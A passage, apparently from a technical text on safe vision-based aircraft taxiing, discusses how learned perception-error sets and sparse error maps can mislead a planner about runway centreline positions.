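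This result assumes that the engineer knows both positions. A set learned from recorded pairs of readings and positions depends on how often each position occurs in the recording. In images from good centreline tracking, with a spread of 0.5 m, about one in 2,700 aircraft with a reading within 10 cm of zero is actually at the marking. A set that omits the marking would be wrong far less than 0.2% of the time on these images, but it would be wrong for every aircraft captured at the marking. Miao and colleagues learned their sets from 5,000 pairs recorded while a safe controller drove, and the sets contained the true state in 91.2% of test cases. A forward contract is fitted state by state, so it avoids this problem if its samples cover the whole strip.

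### Error maps with few images

A planner that looks for places with low error tends to choose places where the error map underestimates the error. Suppose the average error is 0.5 m in each of 100 strips of runway, errors vary by about 0.5 m from image to image, and the map estimates each strip's average from ten images. The estimates will typically be off by 0.16 m, and the lowest will be about 0.1 m, a fifth of the true value. The planner will then detour to a strip that is no better than the others.

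An engineer can give the planner a cautious upper limit on the perception error in each strip instead of the average error. Strips with few images then get high limits, and the planner avoids them. But the machine then collects no new images there, so the limits stay high and the planner keeps avoiding those strips, even where perception is excellent. Someone has to send the machine into them to collect images, with a safety pilot or a second sensor. For the side marking, five labelled images at half-metre intervals from 1 to 3 m would reveal the error, but a controller that avoids every place without data would never record them.
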